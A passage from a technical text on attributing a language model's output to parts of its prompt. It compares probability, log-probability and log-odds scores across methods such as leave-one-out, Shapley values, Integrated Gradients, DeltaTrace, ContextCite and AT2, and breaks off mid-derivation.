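Another option is to exponentiate the average, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It lies between 0 and 1 for any length, whereas the probability of a long response is practically zero. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it in deletion tests of models that reason about images. In the Tuesday example, the geometric mean is 0.813 with the full prompt, 0.333 without A and 0.327 without B. Exponentiation preserves the order of the altered prompts, so the leave-one-out scores always keep the same order as before.

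That guarantee doesn't extend to Shapley values or surrogates, which combine scores from many different prompts. A fall in the average log-probability from -0.1 to -2.1 lowers the geometric mean from 0.90 to 0.12, but an equal fall from -3 to -5 lowers it only from 0.050 to 0.007. The exponentiated score therefore gives much more weight to a part's effect when most of the prompt is still in place, which can change how the parts rank.

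None of these adjustments makes the response tokens count equally. Most words in a long response follow from grammar or from what the model has already written, so their probabilities hardly depend on any particular sentence in the prompt. Suppose that removing a sentence lowers the probability of 199 tokens from 0.99 to 0.98 and that of one token, perhaps a name, from 0.9 to 0.001. The 199 tokens contribute 2.0 nats in total and the name contributes 6.8, so 77% of the score for the whole response comes from one word. The 2.0 nats still exceed the entire score of sentence A in the Tuesday example, although the removal barely affected any of those 199 tokens. Token-by-token scores show whether a total comes mostly from a few large changes or from many small ones.

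### The reference prompt

Every score in nats is relative to a reference prompt. Leave-one-out usually deletes the text, but it can also replace it, which can change the result greatly. Suppose we replace sentence A with "The meeting is on Monday", and the model then gives "Monday" the same probability it gave "Tuesday" before. The raw logits at step 1 stay at 3, 2 and 0, and those at step 2 become 2, 5 and 1. The probability of "Tuesday" falls to 0.047, and A scores 3.00 nats, all from "Tuesday". B still scores 1.82, so the fact now scores clearly higher than the instruction. Deletion measures the effect of giving the model a day at all, which includes making "On" a sensible opening, while replacement measures the effect of giving it Tuesday rather than Monday.

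Deletion also shifts the rest of the prompt and may leave broken text, for which the model's probabilities mean little. A tutorial for Captum, a library of attribution methods for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, uses a prompt about Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, whose interests the model has to list. By default, Captum replaces an absent part with an empty string, so removing the name leaves a sentence without a subject. The tutorial therefore swaps in other plausible details, such as Sarah for Dave and Seattle for Palm Coast. Compared with "Seattle", "Palm Coast" raises the log-probability of "playing golf" and lowers that of "hiking". The tutorial also replaces the city together with the state, and the name together with the pronoun, because a mismatch such as "Seattle, FL" would also be broken text.

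Masking overwrites the chosen tokens with a neutral token, so the other tokens keep their positions. Admoni and colleagues use the padding token, which normally fills up short inputs, for their version of LIME. Yuan and colleagues do the same to measure how much a response depends on the image and how much on the text. They measure the fall in log-probability after masking the image ($D_I$), the text ($D_T$) and both ($D_{IT}$). With only these two parts, the image's Shapley value is $\tfrac12(D_I+D_{IT}-D_T)$. However, a long run of padding in the middle of a prompt is hardly natural text either.

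Shilpika and colleagues avoid choosing a replacement by averaging over all possible tokens. The score of the token at position $i$ is

$$A_i=\ln p(y\mid x)-\ln\sum_v q(v)\,p(y\mid x_{i\to v})$$

Here $x_{i\to v}$ is the prompt with $v$ at position $i$, and $q(v)$ is the probability of $v$ at that position given the rest of the prompt, including the tokens after it. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so they obtain $q$ from Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of $v$ given the earlier tokens by the probability of the later prompt tokens given $v$ and the earlier tokens, then rescale the products to sum to 1.

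A token scores close to zero under this definition if the rest of the prompt makes it predictable. If the prompt states the day twice, masking one mention still leaves "Tuesday" as nearly the only plausible value, so the average barely differs from the original. The low score is reasonable as a measure of what the token adds to the rest of the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the token. If instead five days are equally plausible and the model copies whichever it reads, the probability of the response drops to about a fifth on average, and the token scores about $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats.

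A negative score means the response is less probable with the actual token than with the average alternative. For example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a rambling answer to a question about a text headed "Passage". The tokenizer splits that word in two, and the second token, "age", had a negative score. The method's probabilities favoured the ending of "Sentence" instead. When the researchers changed the heading to "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer.

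The drawback is that, for each prompt token, the model has to process the remaining prompt and the response once for every entry in the vocabulary. With 20 prompt tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is two million sequences. Shilpika and colleagues suggest summing only over the most probable replacements, but they did not test this. Their experiments cover seven prompts and eight models, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters. On six of the models, they compared the method with five others, including LIME, and found it better or about as good in most cases. Seven prompts are too few to show that this holds for language models in general.

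Captum can also average over replacements in a different way, by drawing them from a list, computing the attribution for each and averaging the results. This averages logarithms, while the formula above takes the logarithm of an average. Suppose there are two equally likely replacements, one that leaves the probability of the response at 0.66 and one that lowers it to 0.0066. The average of the two log ratios is 2.30 nats, but the log ratio based on the average probability is only 0.68. A replacement that makes the response very unlikely can dominate the average of logarithms, but it has much less effect on the logarithm of the average when another replacement leaves the probability high.

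### Captum and Inseq

Captum's code for language models closely follows the definition of the score. It runs the model on an altered prompt, turns the last position's logits into log-probabilities and records the value for the first token of the target continuation. It then appends that token to the input and repeats the process for the next one. By default it reuses stored results from earlier steps, so the model doesn't reprocess the prompt for each token. If the user supplies no target, the model generates up to 25 tokens from the original prompt, always choosing the most likely token, and Captum uses this text as the fixed target.

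Captum's default output score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. For leave-one-out and Shapley values, Captum uses the same set of altered prompts to compute one attribution for the whole response and one for each of its tokens. For LIME and a related method, it returns only the attribution for the whole response.

A setting replaces log-probability with probability. The attributions of the tokens no longer add up to that of the response, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Removing A lowers the probability of "On" by 0.37 and that of "Tuesday" by 0.60, but that of "On Tuesday" by only 0.55. The log-probabilities fall by 0.75, 1.03 and 1.78 nats, and the first two add up to the third. Captum's class for gradient methods offers only log-probability, and it adds up the attributions of the tokens to get that of the response.

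Inseq, Sarti and colleagues' library, processes the response one token at a time, and its output scores are called step functions. If users supply their own target text, Inseq skips generation. According to the documentation, users should be careful with such targets because they may differ from anything the model would write naturally.

Inseq's default score is each token's probability, not its log-probability. If a user adds up the attributions over a response, the result, by linearity, explains the sum of the token probabilities, which is not the probability of any text. In the Tuesday example, that sum would give A a score of 0.97 and B a score of 0.59, even though B scores slightly higher than A in nats. The user can get the score defined in this section by turning on Inseq's log-probability option.

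The step functions also include two log-likelihood ratios between an original and an altered context. Both compute the quantity from the start of this section for a single token, but Inseq's code reverses the sign. Pointwise conditional cross-mutual information is in bits, and in-context pointwise V-usable information is in nats. For the token "Tuesday", with the full prompt as the original and the prompt without A as the alternative, they return -1.49 and -1.03. A user who read these as ordinary attribution scores would wrongly conclude that A made the answer less likely.

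### Dividing the measured difference: DeltaTrace

Leave-one-out needs a separate run for every prompt part, which is slow when the parts are thousands of individual tokens. Gradients are faster, but they describe only very small changes to the input, so they can be quite inaccurate when text is removed. In the Tuesday example, restoring B raises the raw logit of "On" by 2, lowers that of "It" by 1 and leaves that of "Sorry" unchanged. Multiplying these changes by the gradient at the full prompt predicts a gain of 0.85 nats for "On", less than half of the actual gain of 1.82. The gradient gives "It" a weight of only 0.26, its probability with the full prompt, although that probability is 0.84 without B.

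In *DELTATRACE*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to attribute the actual difference in log-probability with the speed of a gradient method. They run the model with the same response on the original prompt and on a reference prompt, in which the end-of-sequence token replaces all the tokens to be explained. They then carry the measured difference in the response's summed log-probability back through the network in a single reverse pass, which assigns each token a positive or negative number of nats.

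The pass resembles backpropagation but uses secant slopes instead of tangent slopes. A tangent slope is the derivative at one point. A secant slope is the change in an operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. Suppose an operation squares its input, which is 1 in the reference run and 3 in the original run. The output rises by 8, from 1 to 9. The tangent slope at 3 is 6, and multiplying it by the change in input, 2, gives 12, which is too large. The secant slope is 8 / 2 = 4, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct rise of 8.

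Many operations in a transformer have several inputs that change together. An attention layer, for example, multiplies weights, which control how much one position reads from another, by values, which hold the information it reads. If a weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while a value rises from 1 to 3, their product rises by 1.6. DeltaTrace credits the weight with its change times the average value, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the value with its change times the average weight, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. This splits the joint effect equally, as a Shapley value would for two players.

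For the final log-probability, the rule is a version of the gradient formula for large changes:

$$\Delta\ln p(y)=\sum_v w_v\,(\Delta z_y-\Delta z_v),\qquad w_v\propto\frac{p_1(v)-p_0(v)}{\ln p_1(v)-\ln p_0(v)}$$

Here $\Delta$ means the original run minus the reference run, $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities in those runs, and the weights sum to 1. The fraction is a kind of average of the two probabilities. For "On" and sentence B, the weights are 0.378 for "On", 0.577 for "It" and 0.045 for "Sorry". The sum is 0.577 × 3 + 0.045 × 2 = 1.82 nats, the full measured gain. It depends only on contrasts between candidates, so shifts cancel here too.

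At the input, DeltaTrace multiplies each token's slopes by the difference between its embedding and that of the end-of-sequence token to get the token's share. Every operation passes on exactly what it received, so the shares add up exactly to the measured difference. They can also be summed into scores for sentences or passages. How the total is divided is partly a convention, because another way of splitting the joint effects would give different shares with the same sum. The shares divide the effect of masking everything at once, so a token's share may differ from the drop caused by masking that token alone.

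Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on Qwen3-8B, using 1,243 examples. The main rival was FlashTrace, another 2026 method, which traces importance back through the model's written reasoning. The test masks the top-ranked tokens in 20 steps and records how the log-probability of the fixed response falls. RISE is the area under this curve, so lower values mean the method found influential tokens early. A second measure, MAS, also takes into account whether the sizes of the scores match the falls. DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE on 10 of 13 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11. The table shows some of its clearest wins over FlashTrace and the three tasks where it did not come first on one or both measures. In all three, the model has to find the values of several keys among many entries hidden in a long text.

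| Task | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | MAS, FlashTrace | MAS, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Look up 4 keys | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.194 | 0.201 |
| Look up 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 0.427 | 0.605 |
| Find 8 values of one key | 0.183 | 0.116 | 0.248 | 0.172 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.349 | 0.232 | 0.446 | 0.332 |
| MoreHopQA (combining facts) | 0.128 | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.155 |

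The gap in RISE widens as the number of keys grows. DeltaTrace also had a higher RISE than FlashTrace on all three of these tasks on a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, so the weakness is probably not chance. Yet DeltaTrace's top-ranked tokens contained more of the sentences that hold the requested values. On Qwen3-8B, its top 10% of tokens covered 67% of this evidence with two keys, compared with 46% for FlashTrace, and 14% with eight keys, compared with 8%. A ranking can therefore locate more of the evidence than another ranking while being worse at predicting which deletions hurt most.

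The design of the deletion test also favours DeltaTrace, because the test uses the same summed log-probability and end-of-sequence masking as DeltaTrace, which divides the resulting difference among the tokens. FlashTrace does not start from that difference. The evidence results depend less on that choice, and DeltaTrace came first on all ten retrieval and variable-tracking tasks. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several passages, DeltaTrace found every supporting sentence in 85% of 48 examples. AttnLRP did so in 88%, which is one more example.

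## Probability, log-probability and log-odds

An attribution method can score the target continuation by its probability $p$, its log-probability $\ln p$ or its log-odds $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Captum uses log-probability by default, Inseq uses the probability of each token, and ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al.) uses log-odds. Log-probability and log-odds both increase with $p$, so the choice of scale doesn't change which of two altered prompts makes a response more probable. It can change which sentence of the prompt ranks as most important, depending on the attribution method.

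### Rankings that survive a change of scale

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the target continuation given prompt $x$, and let $h$ be a smooth function whose slope is positive everywhere, such as the logarithm. Leave-one-out gives part $i$ the score $h(p(x)) - h(p(x_{\setminus i}))$. The first term is the same for every part, so one part outscores another exactly when its removal leaves a lower value of $h(p)$. Because $h$ is increasing, its removal also leaves a lower $p$. The ranking is therefore the same on every such scale, and so is the sign of each score. The Tuesday example gives:

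| Output score | Sentence A | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the response | 0.549 | 0.553 |
| Log-probability | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Log-odds | 2.74 | 2.79 |

Ranking sentences by the absolute size of their scores can give a different order in probability than in log-probability. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.5, removing one sentence from the prompt lowers it to 0.1, and removing another raises it to 0.95. In probability the scores are +0.40 and -0.45, so the second sentence ranks higher. In log-probability they are +1.61 and -0.64 nats, so the first ranks higher.

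The proof also assumes exact scores. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the leave-one-out values of all the tokens in a prompt with far fewer model calls than there are tokens. The number of calls depends on the tolerated error and not on the length of the prompt, if the output score responds smoothly enough when the model partly masks a token. That error is in the units of the score. An error of 0.01 nats in a log-probability changes any probability by about 1%, but an error of 0.01 in the probability would be far larger than every score for a response with a probability of one in a million.

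For gradients, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla h(p(x)) = h'(p(x))\,\nabla p(x)$$

At a single prompt, $h'(p(x))$ is one positive number that multiplies every entry of the gradient. With the full prompt in the Tuesday example, switching from probability to log-probability multiplies all the gradients by 1.51, and switching from probability to log-odds multiplies them by 4.46. Neither switch can change how the prompt tokens rank, whether they are ranked by signed gradients or by the gradients' lengths.

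Lerma and Lucas saw something close to this in preliminary tests on image heatmaps. With few exceptions, maps made from gradients of the log-probability and of the probability did not differ noticeably. The tests used Grad-CAM and a variant that integrates gradients along a path. Grad-CAM takes its gradients at a single point, so its two maps should be identical up to overall brightness, but the variant's two maps need not match.

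Both proofs hold only when $h$ is applied to a single number. Applying it to each response token and adding the results gives a different output score, which may not increase when the probability of the response does. Inseq's sum of token probabilities could therefore clearly favour A while the log-probability of the response slightly favoured B.

### Methods that combine several prompts

Shapley values have no such protection, as the geometric mean already showed, because a change of scale stretches some of the differences they average more than others. With three parts, the gap between the Shapley values of parts 1 and 2 is

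$$\phi_1-\phi_2=\tfrac12\big[f(1)-f(2)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(1,3)-f(2,3)\big]$$

where $f(1,3)$ is the output score when only parts 1 and 3 are present. The other four combinations cancel. Take these invented probabilities:

| Parts present | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 0.01 | -4.61 | -4.60 |
| Only 2 | 0.001 | -6.91 | -6.91 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.4 | -0.92 | -0.41 |
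| 2 and 3 | 0.8 | -0.22 | 1.39 |

Part 2's attribution is 0.196 higher than part 1's on the probability scale, but part 1's is higher by 0.805 in log-probability and by 0.260 in log-odds. Part 1 alone makes the response ten times as probable as part 2 alone does, while with part 3 present, part 2 makes it twice as probable as part 1 does. The factor of ten outweighs the factor of two on the log scale, but it has almost no effect on the probability scale because both probabilities are close to zero. Leave-one-out ranks part 2 higher on all three scales because the response has probability 0.4 without part 2 and 0.8 without part 1.

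A linear surrogate can reverse in the same way. If we fit one to all eight combinations by ordinary least squares, the difference between the weights of parts 1 and 2 follows the same formula, so the numbers above apply unchanged.

With only two parts, the Shapley gap is $f(1)-f(2)$, and rescaling $f$ with an increasing function can't change its sign. The Tuesday example is therefore too small to show a reversal. But Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that even two inputs can swap ranks when the method represents an absent input by averaging over its possible values, because the method averages after changing the scale. Suppose a model's log-odds are 2 plus an input that is equally often -2, 0 or 2. Learning that the input is 0 leaves the average log-odds at 2, so the input gets no credit on that scale. However, it raises the average probability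 from 0.79 to 0.88, because it removes uncertainty that had lowered the average.

Kumar and Chandran studied simple statistical models whose Shapley values they could write as formulas. They found that Shapley values can disagree on the sign of an input's share and on which input is most important, and concluded that a model has no unique Shapley explanation. A bank can use the same model to estimate its expected default rate, which calls for probabilities, or to accept and reject applications, which calls for a yes-or-no score.

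Integrated Gradients combines inputs along a path. If $p(\alpha)$ is the probability at point $\alpha$ on the path, the share of coordinate $i$ becomes

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 h'(p(\alpha))\,\frac{\partial p(\alpha)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

and $h'(p(\alpha))$ now varies from one point to the next. For log-probability it equals $1/p$, which gives the most weight to stretches where the response is improbable. For log-odds it equals $1/(p(1-p))$, which also magnifies stretches where the response is almost certain.

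Suppose part 1 alone raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.1 over the first half of the path, and part 2 alone raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 over the second half. On the probability scale, part 1 gets 0.10 and part 2 gets 0.80. On the log-probability scale, part 1 gets 4.61 nats and part 2 gets 2.20. On the log-odds scale, the two are nearly equal, at 4.71 and 4.39.

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines saturation as the flattening of the model's output around the input. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) reports that gradients are of low quality on the flat stretches of a path and of high quality where the output changes quickly. Which stretches are flat depends on the scale. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand adds less than 0.001 to the probability but 6.9 nats to the log-probability.

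### How much the ranking changed in one experiment

Nguyen's May 2026 comparison of raw logits and log-probabilities on OLMoE-1B-7B also covered probabilities. Every run used Integrated Gradients with all-zero embeddings as the reference input, and only the output score changed between runs. The prompts were the first 120 questions in the validation set of Natural Questions Open, a public collection of factual questions, and the model answered them by always choosing the most likely token.

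| Scores compared | Spearman correlation | Overlap of the top five prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Raw logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The lowest agreement is between log-probability and probability, the only two of these scores that always rise and fall together.

Nguyen's explanation is that attribution depends on gradients, which differ between the three scores. This is enough for the raw logit, which ignores the other candidates, but it leaves out a step for log-probability and probability. Nguyen points out that the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the token's own probability. At any single input, this factor is the same for all prompt tokens, so by the proof above it can't change their order. It can change their order in this experiment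 because Integrated Gradients adds up gradients from many inputs, and the answer token's probability differs between them. That probability is presumably low near the all-zeros end of the path, where the input holds no information, so gradients from there would get little weight when the score is probability but full weight when it is log-probability.

The numerical error on this model can be large. In a separate test on 60 of the questions, with the raw logit as the score, the median gap between the sum of the shares and the total change in the score was 56% of that change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen held OLMoE's selection of subnetworks fixed, the gap with 200 steps fell to 17%.

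The score comparison doesn't separate this error from the effect of the weighting. Plain gradients at the real input would provide a control that needs little compute. With them, the probability and log-probability of a single token must give identical rankings, so any difference would be numerical. The correlation of 0.47 therefore shows that the choice of scale can matter a lot in practice, but it is a poor guide to how much it would matter for another model or for longer answers.

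### Log-odds

For a single token $y$, the log-odds have a simple form in terms of raw logits:

$$\ln\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)} = z_y-\ln\sum_{v\neq y}e^{z_v}$$

The log-odds of a token $y$ is $\log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$. Both $p(y)$ and $1-p(y)$ have the same softmax denominator, which cancels in the ratio. This leaves the logit of $y$ minus the log-sum-exp of the other tokens' logits. Adding the same constant to every logit changes both terms equally, so the log-odds stays the same.

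With the full prompt, "Tuesday" has log-odds of $5-\ln(e^2+e^1)=2.69$. Without sentence A, its log-odds are -0.69, so A scores 3.38. A therefore multiplies the odds of "Tuesday" by 29 but its probability by only 2.8.

The two scales differ most when $p$ is close to 1. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of how Llama 2 handles an instruction not to say a certain word, gives the example of a rise from 99% to 99.9999%. The log-probability grows by only 0.01 nats, although this rise takes a large change in the model's logits. The log-odds grow by 9.2. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap internal activations between two runs of a model, describes the same problem with log-probability. Once the correct answer is the model's top guess, the log-probability stops rising meaningfully, even though the model's confidence can still grow a lot.

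This is a good argument for using log-odds to study a model's internals, but a weaker one for using them to explain why a text appeared. In log-odds, going from 99% to 99.9999% is as large a change as going from 1% to 99%. A prompt sentence that causes the first change hardly affects what the model writes, whereas the second change makes an unlikely text almost certain. In log-probability, these changes are 0.01 and 4.6 nats, which is closer to what a reader of the response would want to know.

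For long responses, the choice between log-probability and log-odds hardly matters. Log-odds equal $\ln p-\ln(1-p)$, and the second term approaches zero as $p$ does. A 200-token response in which each token has a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about $7\times10^{-10}$, so its log-odds and log-probability differ by less than a billionth of a nat.

This holds for the log-odds of the whole response. Adding up the log-odds of each token gives a different score, which is not the log-odds of any text. In the Tuesday example, A scores 4.95 and B scores 2.92 on this sum, whereas the log-odds of the response put B slightly ahead. The sum favors A because only A affects "Tuesday", and the model gives "Tuesday" a higher probability than the other token, so the change of scale enlarges the effect on "Tuesday" more.

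Code should also compute log-odds from the logits rather than from a stored probability. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common for language models, 0.999 rounds to 1, which makes the log-odds infinite.

### ContextCite and AT2

ContextCite (2024) is the best-known method that uses log-odds to attribute text to a prompt. It uses LASSO, the penalised regression described earlier, to fit a linear surrogate to the log-odds of the original response, or of one statement in it. Each reduced prompt keeps a random subset of the context's sentences, with all subsets equally likely. The published tests used 32 to 256 reduced prompts per fit, which can be enough only if most sentences have little effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on a summarisation task and a question-answering task, and found that even in long contexts, removing a sentence rarely changed the probability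 of a given statement by a factor of two or more. In their tests, ContextCite with 32 reduced prompts did at least as well as methods based on attention, gradients or text similarity.

Log-odds suit a linear fit because they can take any value, as a linear function can, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Suppose a response has odds of 0.01 when two sentences are missing from the prompt, and each sentence multiplies the odds by 30. The probability is 0.010 with neither sentence, 0.231 with either one and 0.9 with both. In log-odds, each sentence adds 3.40 whether or not the other is present, so a linear fit is exact. In probability, a sentence adds 0.22 on its own but 0.67 when the other is present, so the sentences seem to reinforce each other. In log-probability, a sentence adds 3.15 nats on its own but only 1.36 when the other is present, so they seem partly redundant.

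The effects of real sentences may not combine this neatly. In one of the paper's examples, a response about the weather in Antarctica depended mainly on two sentences, and removing both changed the log-odds by close to the sum of the changes from removing each one alone.

The argument from bounds applies more to raw probability than to log-probability, which has no lower limit and can only go wrong near its upper limit of 0. *SPEX* (2025), a later surrogate method that also fits interactions between parts, uses the average log-probability per token of the original output. It cites ContextCite as a precedent for this, although ContextCite fits log-odds. For long outputs, the two scores differ only by the division by length. For short outputs, an interaction can have a different sign on each scale, as the example above shows.

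ContextCite has to run the model at least 32 more times for every response it explains. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) moves most of this computation into a single training stage. Its method, AT2, scores a sentence by the response's attention to it. Some attention heads are much more informative than others, so AT2 learns one coefficient per head. Training uses 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model.

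The coefficients maximise the Pearson correlation between AT2's predictions and the log-odds of the response. Pearson correlation measures how close a relationship is to linear, so the choice of log-odds matters here as it does in ContextCite. But the correlation stays the same if all the coefficients double, so AT2's scores can rank sentences, but a score of 2 does not mean a change of 2 in the log-odds.

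AT2 performed about as well as surrogates that used many removals for each response. On Llama-3.1-8B, computing AT2's scores took less than half as long as one run of the model. On questions that combine facts from two passages, using AT2 to discard irrelevant passages improved the answers more than using a surrogate with 32 removals did.

### Log-odds gradients and training documents

Researchers who trace a model's behaviour to its training documents used log-odds before ContextCite did. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) used them because the training loss $-\ln p$ equals $\ln(1+e^{-f})$ when $f$ is the log-odds of the correct answer. This is the loss of ordinary yes-or-no logistic regression, for which they already had a method. TRAK then multiplies its scores by a factor based on $1-p$ to convert effects on the log-odds back into effects on the loss.

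Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* that the output score had little effect on how well their method retrieved documents that support a fact. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct document always comes first, was 0.295 with gradients of the loss, 0.293 with log-odds and 0.288 with raw logits. But they multiplied each token's log-odds gradient by $p-1$, which turns it back into the gradient of the loss. The first two results were therefore bound to be nearly equal, and the comparison doesn't show whether log-odds gradients help on their own.

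In October 2026, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reported tests without that factor. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value, so the model could only have learned each fact from the documents stating it. One test used 50 facts with 50 documents each, plus an equal number of distractors that copied the wording of the test questions but described other functions. The table shows the share of the 50 correct documents that a simple gradient method ranked in its top 50.

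| Document tokens counted | Gradients of $\ln p$ | Gradients of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| The ten with the highest scores | 0.30 | 1.00 |

They also removed the top-ranked documents from another dataset and retrained the model. Accuracy on the facts fell by 8% when TRAK ranked the documents with its usual factor, and by 40% when it ranked them without the factor.

This is consistent with the proof about gradients. For a single token, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only by the factor $1-p$. But a document contains many tokens with different values of $p$, and dropping the factor multiplies the weight of a token at $p=0.99$ by 100 and that of a token at $p=0.5$ by only 2. The trained model often assigns high probability to the words that state a fact, so gradients of $\ln p$ suppressed the tokens that mattered.

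These results concern training documents, and the same change could make prompt attribution worse. In the earlier example, removing a sentence barely affects 199 confident tokens but makes a name very unlikely. The name accounts for 77% of the log-probability score. If we add up token log-odds instead, each of the 199 tokens contributes 0.70 and the name contributes 9.1, so the name's share drops to 6%.

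## Which tokens to explain and what to hold fixed

In the Tuesday example, the target continuation is the whole response. Real responses can run to hundreds of tokens, and a reader often wants an explanation for just one word or sentence, so whoever runs the attribution has to choose which tokens to score. They also have to decide whether the model's own earlier words can receive credit, because those words are part of the input when the model writes the next one.

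### Three questions about one response

Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". The word "noir" depends on the prefix "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely, and on "black", which determines the adjective. Integrated Gradients gives most of the credit to the prefix when both the prompt and the prefix can receive it, and to "black" when only the prompt can.

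The table applies this to the Tuesday example, with leave-one-out scores in nats. It assumes that deleting "On" from the prefix would lower the probability of "Tuesday" from 0.936 to 0.6.

| Question | Output score | Eligible features | A | B | "On" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What predicted "Tuesday"? | $\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | prompt and prefix | 1.03 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Which prompt parts mattered for "Tuesday", given the prefix? | $\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | prompt | 1.03 | 0.00 | – |
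| Which prompt parts mattered for "On Tuesday"? | $\ln p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)$ | prompt | 1.78 | 1.82 | – |

Scoring only "Tuesday" puts sentence A first, while scoring the whole response puts B slightly ahead.

Holding the prefix fixed means that its tokens stay in the model's input and the attribution method never varies them. This doesn't change the prompt's scores under leave-one-out, because each prompt token's score comes from removing that token alone in either case. It can change them under Integrated Gradients, because a prefix that the method varies fades in from the reference input together with the prompt, whereas a fixed prefix is fully present from the start of the path. On OLMoE-1B-7B, Nguyen found that the two settings ranked the prompt tokens with a Spearman correlation of 0.63 and shared 56% of their top five. Part of this difference may again be numerical error.

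### The Attribution Contract

To keep such questions apart, Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes an attribution should specify five things, which together form an Attribution Contract. Their initials spell SCOPE. For the question of which prompt sentences mattered for "Tuesday", given the prefix, they are:

- Score: the log-probability of the token
- Conditioning, or what stays fixed: the prefix "On"
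- Output: the token "Tuesday"
- Process: generation from left to right, one token at a time
- Eligible features: sentences A and B

The generation process matters most for models that don't produce text one token at a time. A diffusion language model refines a whole sequence over many rounds, so it has no prefix in the usual sense. If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a researcher can ask which round determined that the answer would be "Paris" rather than another capital, and the eligible features are then the rounds.

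Nguyen acknowledges that the contract doesn't specify which question to choose. It also omits the reference prompt, which can matter just as much. Sentence A's score for the whole response was 1.78 nats when the sentence was deleted and 3.00 nats when its day was changed to Monday, even though all five parts of the contract were the same in both cases.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading high scores on the prefix as evidence that the prompt didn't matter. To see how much attribution the prefix can receive, Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on the 120 factual questions, scoring every earlier token. On average, the model's own answer so far received 29% of the absolute attribution, slightly more than the question's 25%, even though no answer was longer than 16 tokens. The system prompt received 10%. The remaining 36% went to the chat's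 formatting tokens, especially the one at the start of the input, which attracts attention without carrying any content.

The mistake can lead a developer to the wrong fix. Suppose a summary contains a fact that is not in the source document. The developer attributes the false token to everything before it and finds most of the credit on the preceding words of the summary. A word in a fluent sentence usually depends heavily on the words just before it, so a true statement could produce the same pattern. The result therefore doesn't show that the model invented the fact from its own text, with no influence from the document.

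Nguyen's solution is to hold the summary fixed up to the false token and attribute that token only to the document. The attribution may then point to a sentence that the model misread. This works if the error begins at that token. If the summary already made the false claim two sentences earlier, the fixed prefix supplies it, and perhaps no sentence in the document will score high. The developer then needs to explain the first mention.

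### Scoring one statement

ContextCite lets a user select any statement in a response. For a statement that runs from token $i$ to token $j$, Cohen-Wang and colleagues replace the probability of the whole response with

$$p(r_i,\dots,r_j \mid C, Q, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

where $C$ is the context, $Q$ the query and $r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}$ the response so far. The rest of the method stays the same. In the published tests, the researchers split each response into sentences and attributed each one separately.

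As with single tokens, a prompt sentence's leave-one-out scores for consecutive statements add up to its score for the whole response if the scores are in nats, but not if they are in log-odds.

Because the earlier text stays fixed, attribution can miss the source of a repeated claim. Suppose a model's report gives a company's revenue in the first paragraph and again in the conclusion. The source sentence in the prompt may score high for the first mention but close to zero for the second, because the model can copy the figure from its own text. A reader who clicks on the figure in the conclusion may then wrongly think that it has no source.

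Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use AT2, the later method, to attribute answers to the reasoning that a model writes before answering, which they call thought attribution. They note that the final response is often a highly condensed version of this reasoning. In their tests of thought attribution, an answer could be attributed to sentences from either the reasoning or the context. However, such an attribution only shows each sentence's direct effect on the answer. If the model copied a number from the context into its reasoning and then into its answer, the reasoning may get most of the credit.

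### Direct and indirect influence

Suppose a prompt includes a note with the day of a meeting. The model first writes "The note says Tuesday" and then answers "Tuesday". If we remove the note but keep the model's first sentence, the probability of the final token falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, because that sentence still contains the day. The note therefore scores only 0.01 nats, even though it caused the answer.

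The note's influence on the final token is mostly indirect, since it passes through text that the model wrote earlier. Let $x$ be the prompt with the note, $x'$ the prompt without it, and $a$ the answer. Let $c$ be the text that the model wrote before answering, and $c'$ what it would have written without the note. The full change in the answer's log-probability then splits into two terms:

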